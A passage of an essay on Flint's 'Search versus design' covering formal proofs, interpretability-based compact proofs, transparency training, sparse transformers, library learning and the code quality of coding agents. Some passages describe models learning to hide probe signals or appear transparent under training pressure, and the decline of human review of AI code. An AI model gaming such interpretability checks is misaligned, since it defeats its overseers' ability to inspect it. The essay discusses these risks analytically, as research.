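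EASA accepts, however, that developers may not always be able to find out enough about how a system works. It then looks for other ways to reduce the remaining risk, such as monitoring the system or providing a backup. The analogy supports Flint on one point, since neither agency treats a good test record as sufficient. But it doesn't show that people must understand a component before they can use it at all, because regulators can limit what a poorly understood component does, which is close to Shah's advice.

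### Proof without understanding

Another commenter on Flint's essay proposed formal proof as a different substitute for understanding. The commenter compared a sorting program that has excellent documentation with one that has a formal proof that it sorts. People can be sure the second program works even if they cannot follow its code.

Mathematics now offers an example. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find determinants of large tables efficiently, but the proofs establish that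 no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent.

Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step against the rules of logic. A mathematician who trusts the checker can rely on the result without following the argument, but they must still read the statement and its definitions, because a valid proof may prove the wrong statement.

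The same applies to programs. A formal specification is a mathematically exact statement of what a system must do. A specification for sorting might require that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Someone has to notice the omission, because the proof checker cannot.

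Formal proof can also reveal mistakes that people miss in systems they understand. Stijn de Gouw and colleagues (2015) tried to verify Java's standard sorting program, which people had designed and documented, and had used for years. They found that it could crash on certain very large lists, because its designers' reasoning about how much memory it needed was wrong. In Flint's terms, the program's story was simple but not quite accurate.

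For many tasks, nobody can write the specification. The commenter gave the example of a network that turns pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. No one has an exact definition of a convincing zebra, and "does what its users would want" is even harder to define. A formal proof can therefore replace understanding how a system works, but someone still has to understand what the system should do.

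### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Even with a clear specification, a proof about a trained network may take too much computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied whether understanding a network could shorten the proof. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4 (about 17 million) possible lists, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by trying them all. This took about 2^47 arithmetic operations per network and showed that the average accuracy was 99.92%.

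The researchers then worked out how the networks did the task. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies the number that gets the most attention. Because of how attention combines the numbers in a list, a network that is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on the more complicated lists related to them. Checking only the simpler lists took about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every list, and proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

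Using more of the explanation reduced the work to about 2^21 operations, but the accuracy Gross and colleagues could prove fell to 70.2%. The networks' actual accuracy was unchanged, but the explanation left out small irregularities, and a proof has to cover the worst way these could combine. When the explanation matched a network more closely, they could prove a higher accuracy with a proof of the same length. This gives a way to measure how good an explanation is, which Flint's definition of a helpful story lacks. The standard is hard to meet even for these networks, which have one layer and do a task that takes one line of ordinary code.

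Later work has extended the method, but not yet to anything like a deployed model. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing explanations of the same kind of network into proofs, so researchers could compare the explanations by the accuracy each proof guaranteed. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave a formal proof for a part of modular-addition networks that earlier researchers had left unexplained.

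In those studies, people had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a second model that describes activity across many layers in terms of shared features. When the researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories, they got meaningful bounds for individual layers, but the errors added up until the bound for the whole model was worthless.

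Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a narrower result. Their algorithms automatically find a circuit that is guaranteed to agree with the full model across a continuous range of inputs, which no finite number of tests could establish. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, plans to give up strict proof and instead estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe. Flint wants a property that never fails, which an estimate would not establish, but an estimate based on the model's internal workings could account for failures too rare to appear in testing.

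## Can machines produce an artifact and its explanation together?

Flint wants computers to take over both halves of the design loop, construction and factorization, so that people receive an artifact together with a helpful story about it. Doing both at once should be easier than explaining a finished artifact, which may have no story that is both simple and accurate, because a designer who is still building can discard versions that work but are hard to explain. *Search versus design* contrasts trees, which still puzzle biologists, with search engines, which engineers built from billions of lines of code in a few years. The comparison is loose, since Flint also suspects that trees are far more sophisticated than modern operating systems.

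Paul Christiano liked the essay but suspected that "design" was a catch-all for many complicated activities, of which factorization was only one. Flint granted that automating design might be the same problem as building AI. But an automated designer would only have to make what machine learning can already make, which is less demanding than matching everything human designers do.

Rohin Shah, summarizing the essay in the Alignment Newsletter, thought the proposal was close to existing schemes that keep a person in the loop. In those schemes, people provide information about what they want and check that the system is doing it. A system that also produced a story for them to check would fit these schemes naturally, though its value would depend largely on whether they could verify the story.

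### Stories that do no work

Christiano's main objection was that even if a search looks for a network and a story together, the network still works because of the evaluation, not the story. He thought the result might be about as unsafe as before. When an engineer chooses a steel beam because a calculation shows that it will hold up the roof, the calculation is a story that explains why the beam is there. A trained network is there because it scored well, and an explanation added later played no part in that. Christiano admitted that the line is blurry, since most designs also need a few rounds of testing. The difference matters most in new conditions, because the engineer can redo the calculation for heavier snow, while a good score covers only the conditions in which the network was evaluated.

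Flint's planets example shows how such a search could go wrong. Suppose the civilization without Newton's physics trains its model to output a written explanation along with the planets' positions. Its engineers can check the positions against the sky, but they can't check the explanation against a law they don't know, so they reward explanations that are short and sound plausible. If a is the predictor and s is the explanation, the reward is R(a, s) = A(a) + P(s), where A measures accuracy and P measures plausibility. Neither term depends on whether s matches a, so a false explanation gets the same reward as the true one if it sounds equally plausible, and a higher reward if it sounds more plausible.

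Another reader pointed out that the model might not contain Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers predicted positions in the sky without them. The law of gravity would then be a true story about the planets but not about the model, and Flint's proposal requires stories that are true of the artifact.

Flint replied to Christiano that a story doesn't have to make the artifact work. An air conditioner runs just as well without its manual, and the manufacturer may have written the manual after building the machine. The manual is helpful if it accurately explains how the air conditioner works. But Flint conceded that a search over pairs of artifacts and stories could not ensure that the stories are accurate, because checking that requires understanding the candidates, and a search doesn't involve understanding them. Flint hoped instead for a process that builds the artifact piece by piece and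 its story alongside.

The concession may go slightly too far. The formula lacks a term F(a, s) that measures how well the story fits the artifact, but the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues supply one for very small networks. Under their method, an explanation gets credit only if it helps a computer prove something about the network, however plausible it sounds. A search could in principle use such a score, but nobody has one that works for large networks.

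### Training a network to be explainable

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thought Flint distinguished too sharply between post-hoc interpretability and intrinsic interpretability, which changes how engineers build or train a model. Engineers can turn a tool for inspecting models into a training objective by rewarding the model for whatever the tool measures. *Transparency Trichotomy*, which develops Hubinger's classification of these methods, warns that training for transparency is only as hard to game as the measure it uses. It suggests training for broad properties that are fairly easy to satisfy, since these put less optimization pressure on the measure. One commenter on *Transparency Trichotomy* objected that nobody understands what "understanding a model" means well enough to optimize for it.

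*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account written after long exchanges with Olah, compares such training to asking students to show their work. It also notes the risk that the model will learn to look transparent without being so.

Mike Wu and colleagues (2018) had already tried something of this kind with networks for medical predictions. As their measure, they used the size of a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, that imitates the network's outputs. They trained the network to minimize L(θ) + λΩ(θ), where L is the usual error, Ω is the average number of questions needed per case, and λ sets the weight of Ω. Because Ω has no usable gradient, they trained another small network to estimate it.

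Flint had hoped for a network with a simple story and was disappointed. The penalty makes the network's outputs resemble a tree's, but the network need not work like a tree inside. On one task, the two agreed on about 85–90% of test cases. In the other 10–15%, where a doctor would most want an explanation, the tree gives the opposite answer from the network.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, describes a more ambitious programme, in which engineers inspect what a model would learn from each training example and accept only part of that learning. For example, an ordinary gradient step on a text that solves arithmetic problems in the voice of a pirate would make the model both better at arithmetic and more likely to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the step down by measuring how far the gradient points along each labelled feature's direction,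 weighted by how active that feature is. An engineer can then see "pirate" and "arithmetic" as separate items.

Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns to represent the same behaviour another way. Goodfire reports that other algorithms make it possible to choose what the model learns, though so far mainly for fairly simple behaviours.

A similar problem arises with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. If engineers penalize a model whenever a probe detects something unwanted, the model may learn to hide the signal without changing the behaviour. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Goodfire's researchers used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up. When one probe flags a likely hallucination, the model reconsiders it, and separate probes grade retractions and corrections. The reward probes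 run on a frozen copy of the original model, so the new model can't raise its score by rearranging its own internal activity. Goodfire reports that this kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. The method reduces the opportunity for gaming but doesn't eliminate it, because the text can still drift towards whatever the frozen copy rates too highly.

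Goodfire also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another that is kept out of training. It admits that the two sets may share assumptions, and that this and other solutions are still hypothetical. Although the title uses the word "designing", Goodfire still intends to build networks by gradient descent, not by hand. The method is therefore a better-steered form of search, and it doesn't give anyone a story about the finished model.

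### Restricting what search can find

Engineers can search only among models that people can read, instead of rewarding explainability. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). One of Rudin's example models predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin found it about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

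Rudin's general argument is that a limited amount of data can't single out one best model. If a model is wrong on 10% of 1,000 test cases, chance alone moves that figure by about one percentage point, since √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) is about 0.0095. Many different models will therefore be nearly as accurate as the best, and a large enough group is likely to include a simple one. Simple models can be harder to find, however. Flint liked this point because once researchers have worked out a good algorithm for finding such models, everyone can reuse it.

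Flint compared Rudin's models to screwdrivers, which people understand on sight. He argued that restricting engineers to such designs gives up too much, because a 3D printer can also be understandable if it comes with a good manual. He also argued that a model's simplicity on paper is a poor guide to how easy people find it, for the same reasons that led him to his own definition of "simple". The approach has a practical limit too. Rudin's group built image networks whose labels are explained by showing similar parts of training pictures, but the early layers that determine what counts as similar remain opaque.

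A language model is far too complicated for a rule list. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead restricted the connections in small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. This restriction resembles the penalty on connections that made evolved networks modular, but here the researchers imposed it to make the network readable.

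They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and removed as much of each model as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. One circuit uses just nine connections to determine whether to close a string of text with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another distinguishes which kind it was, and an attention head copies that information to the place where the string ends.

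Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation did what a helpful story should do, because it let the researchers predict a failure that the original task didn't reveal.

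Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best models. For a model of fixed size, more sparsity makes the circuits easier to understand but the predictions worse. Making the whole model larger improves both, but the researchers could not yet keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. People also had to write the explanations afterwards, which took about a day per circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that explains a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time. The pipeline did not work nearly as well on ordinary models.

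### Programs that build their own vocabulary

Library-learning systems come closer to Flint's loop because they alternate between solving problems and extracting reusable functions from the solutions. The best known is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021. It starts with a few basic operations and uses a neural network to guide its search for short programs that solve a set of problems.

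Suppose the system has found three programs that count how many numbers in a list L are greater than 5, greater than 0 and greater than 12. The first is count(filter(greater-than 5, L)), which has five symbols, and the other two differ only in the number. Together they take 15 symbols. The system can use five symbols to define a function f(n, L) for the shared pattern, and then write each program in three, such as f(5, L). The total falls to 14, so the function is worth keeping. With ten such programs, the total would fall from 50 to 35.

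The new function then helps solve harder problems. A program can sort a list of different numbers by using f to count how many are larger than each one. A number goes last if none are larger, second to last if one is larger, and so on. DreamCoder built a sorting program similarly, using a function that finds the nth largest number. That function used simpler ones that DreamCoder had extracted earlier.

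Shorter programs are also much quicker to find. With 20 symbols there are 3.2 million sequences of five, but with f as a 21st symbol there are only 9,261 sequences of three. A search that faces many related problems can therefore save a great deal of work by factorizing. Flint wrote that search has no need to factorize, which is true of a search that tries to solve one problem by brute force.

LILO, a 2023 system by Gabriel Grand, Lionel Wong and colleagues, adds the function descriptions that DreamCoder lacks. A language model proposes solutions, a separate algorithm extracts the repeated code, and the language model then gives each new function a name and a short description. For f, these might be "count_greater_than" and a line about what it returns. The descriptions helped the language model use the functions in later problems. A misleading description would tend to cause mistakes there,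 so performance on those problems gives some evidence of whether the descriptions are accurate.

These systems work in small, purpose-built languages, and they choose functions mainly to shorten the code. Flint rejected code length as a measure of simplicity. Still, the systems show that a machine can do a modest form of factorization.

### Do coding agents factorize?

In 2020, Christiano hoped that future designers might be AI systems, and this has come true for ordinary software. A coding agent is a language model that edits code, runs the tests and submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before merging. Search produced the agent, but its output has named functions and comments that people can read.

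AI coding agents do refactor code, which means reorganizing it without changing what it does. This is close to what Flint means by factorization. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined 51,412 refactorings in open-source Java projects and found that agents explicitly set out to refactor in 26.1% of their commits (saved sets of changes). The stated reason was usually to make the code easier to maintain or read, but the measurable improvements in structure were small.

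Agents seem worse than people at noticing that a suitable part already exists. On one measure of repetition in *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), agents' pull requests scored 0.29 and people's 0.15. A standard complexity measure showed little difference, but it scored 85% of the changes as zero, so it was unlikely to reveal one. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) also found repeated text and overly complicated functions in agents' bug fixes, though it attributed the differences between agents largely to how much code each had changed. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), quality on several measures varies more from one agent to another than between agents and people, so a single average for "AI code" can mislead.

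Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested more directly whether code is easy to build on. They took real software projects, deleted the bodies of certain functions, and had an agent rewrite them, keeping only versions that passed the existing tests. Agents then did a further task, starting from either the rewritten code or the human original.

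In 12 of 16 model-benchmark combinations, agents solved fewer of the later tasks when they built on agent code than when they built on human code. The largest drop was from 45.2% to 32.0%. Standard complexity measures mostly did not explain the gap. The clearest signals were small differences in how functions checked their inputs and handled errors. In Flint's terms, both versions came with the same story, but the agent's version more often departed from what the next builder needed. The human code had an advantage, because the later tasks and their tests came from projects that had developed around it. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are also well behind the best ones available now.

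### Trusting the code without trusting the agent

Flint describes copying code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, but only after understanding how it works. It doesn't matter much whether the stranger who posted it is careless or malicious, because the reader can judge the code itself. An engineer can likewise accept a short sorting program from a coding agent after understanding it, or ask for a formal proof. This gives the engineer reason to trust that program, but not the agent or the next program it writes.

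This gives readable code an advantage over the written explanation in the planets example. An agent's comments may be just as plausible and just as false, but a reader can compare each comment with the code below it. This check requires someone to read the code, and even then it can fail. For years, programmers in the Underhanded C Contest managed to write innocent-looking code that secretly did something harmful.

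*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had called for doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The share that developers later reverted did not rise.

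Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The steady revert rate is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but He and colleagues warn that it misses many defects and is a poor measure of how easy the code will be to maintain. People at the company were reading less of the code, even though they could understand it. The company's confidence in the code increasingly rested on tests, other opaque models and the lack of visible trouble so far, which is much closer to black-box testing than to the trust Flint had in mind.

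There is also a limit to what agents can design. A coding agent asked for a program that tells cats from dogs will normally write a short, readable script that trains a neural network, and the network is still opaque. The commenter who raised the horse and zebra pictures doubted that any designer could avoid this for such a task. Telling the animals apart may take more information about them than a person can hold in mind, even if each small part of the program makes sense.

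Another reader had raised a related problem with Flint two months earlier. Suppose people design a learning system, understand every part of it, and then have it read a book. Its learning algorithm produces what it learns from the book, and the designers may not understand that knowledge at all. Flint agreed that a good AI system would probably use search internally, both to make sense of its observations and to find plans, and argued only that design should play some part in building the architecture around that search.
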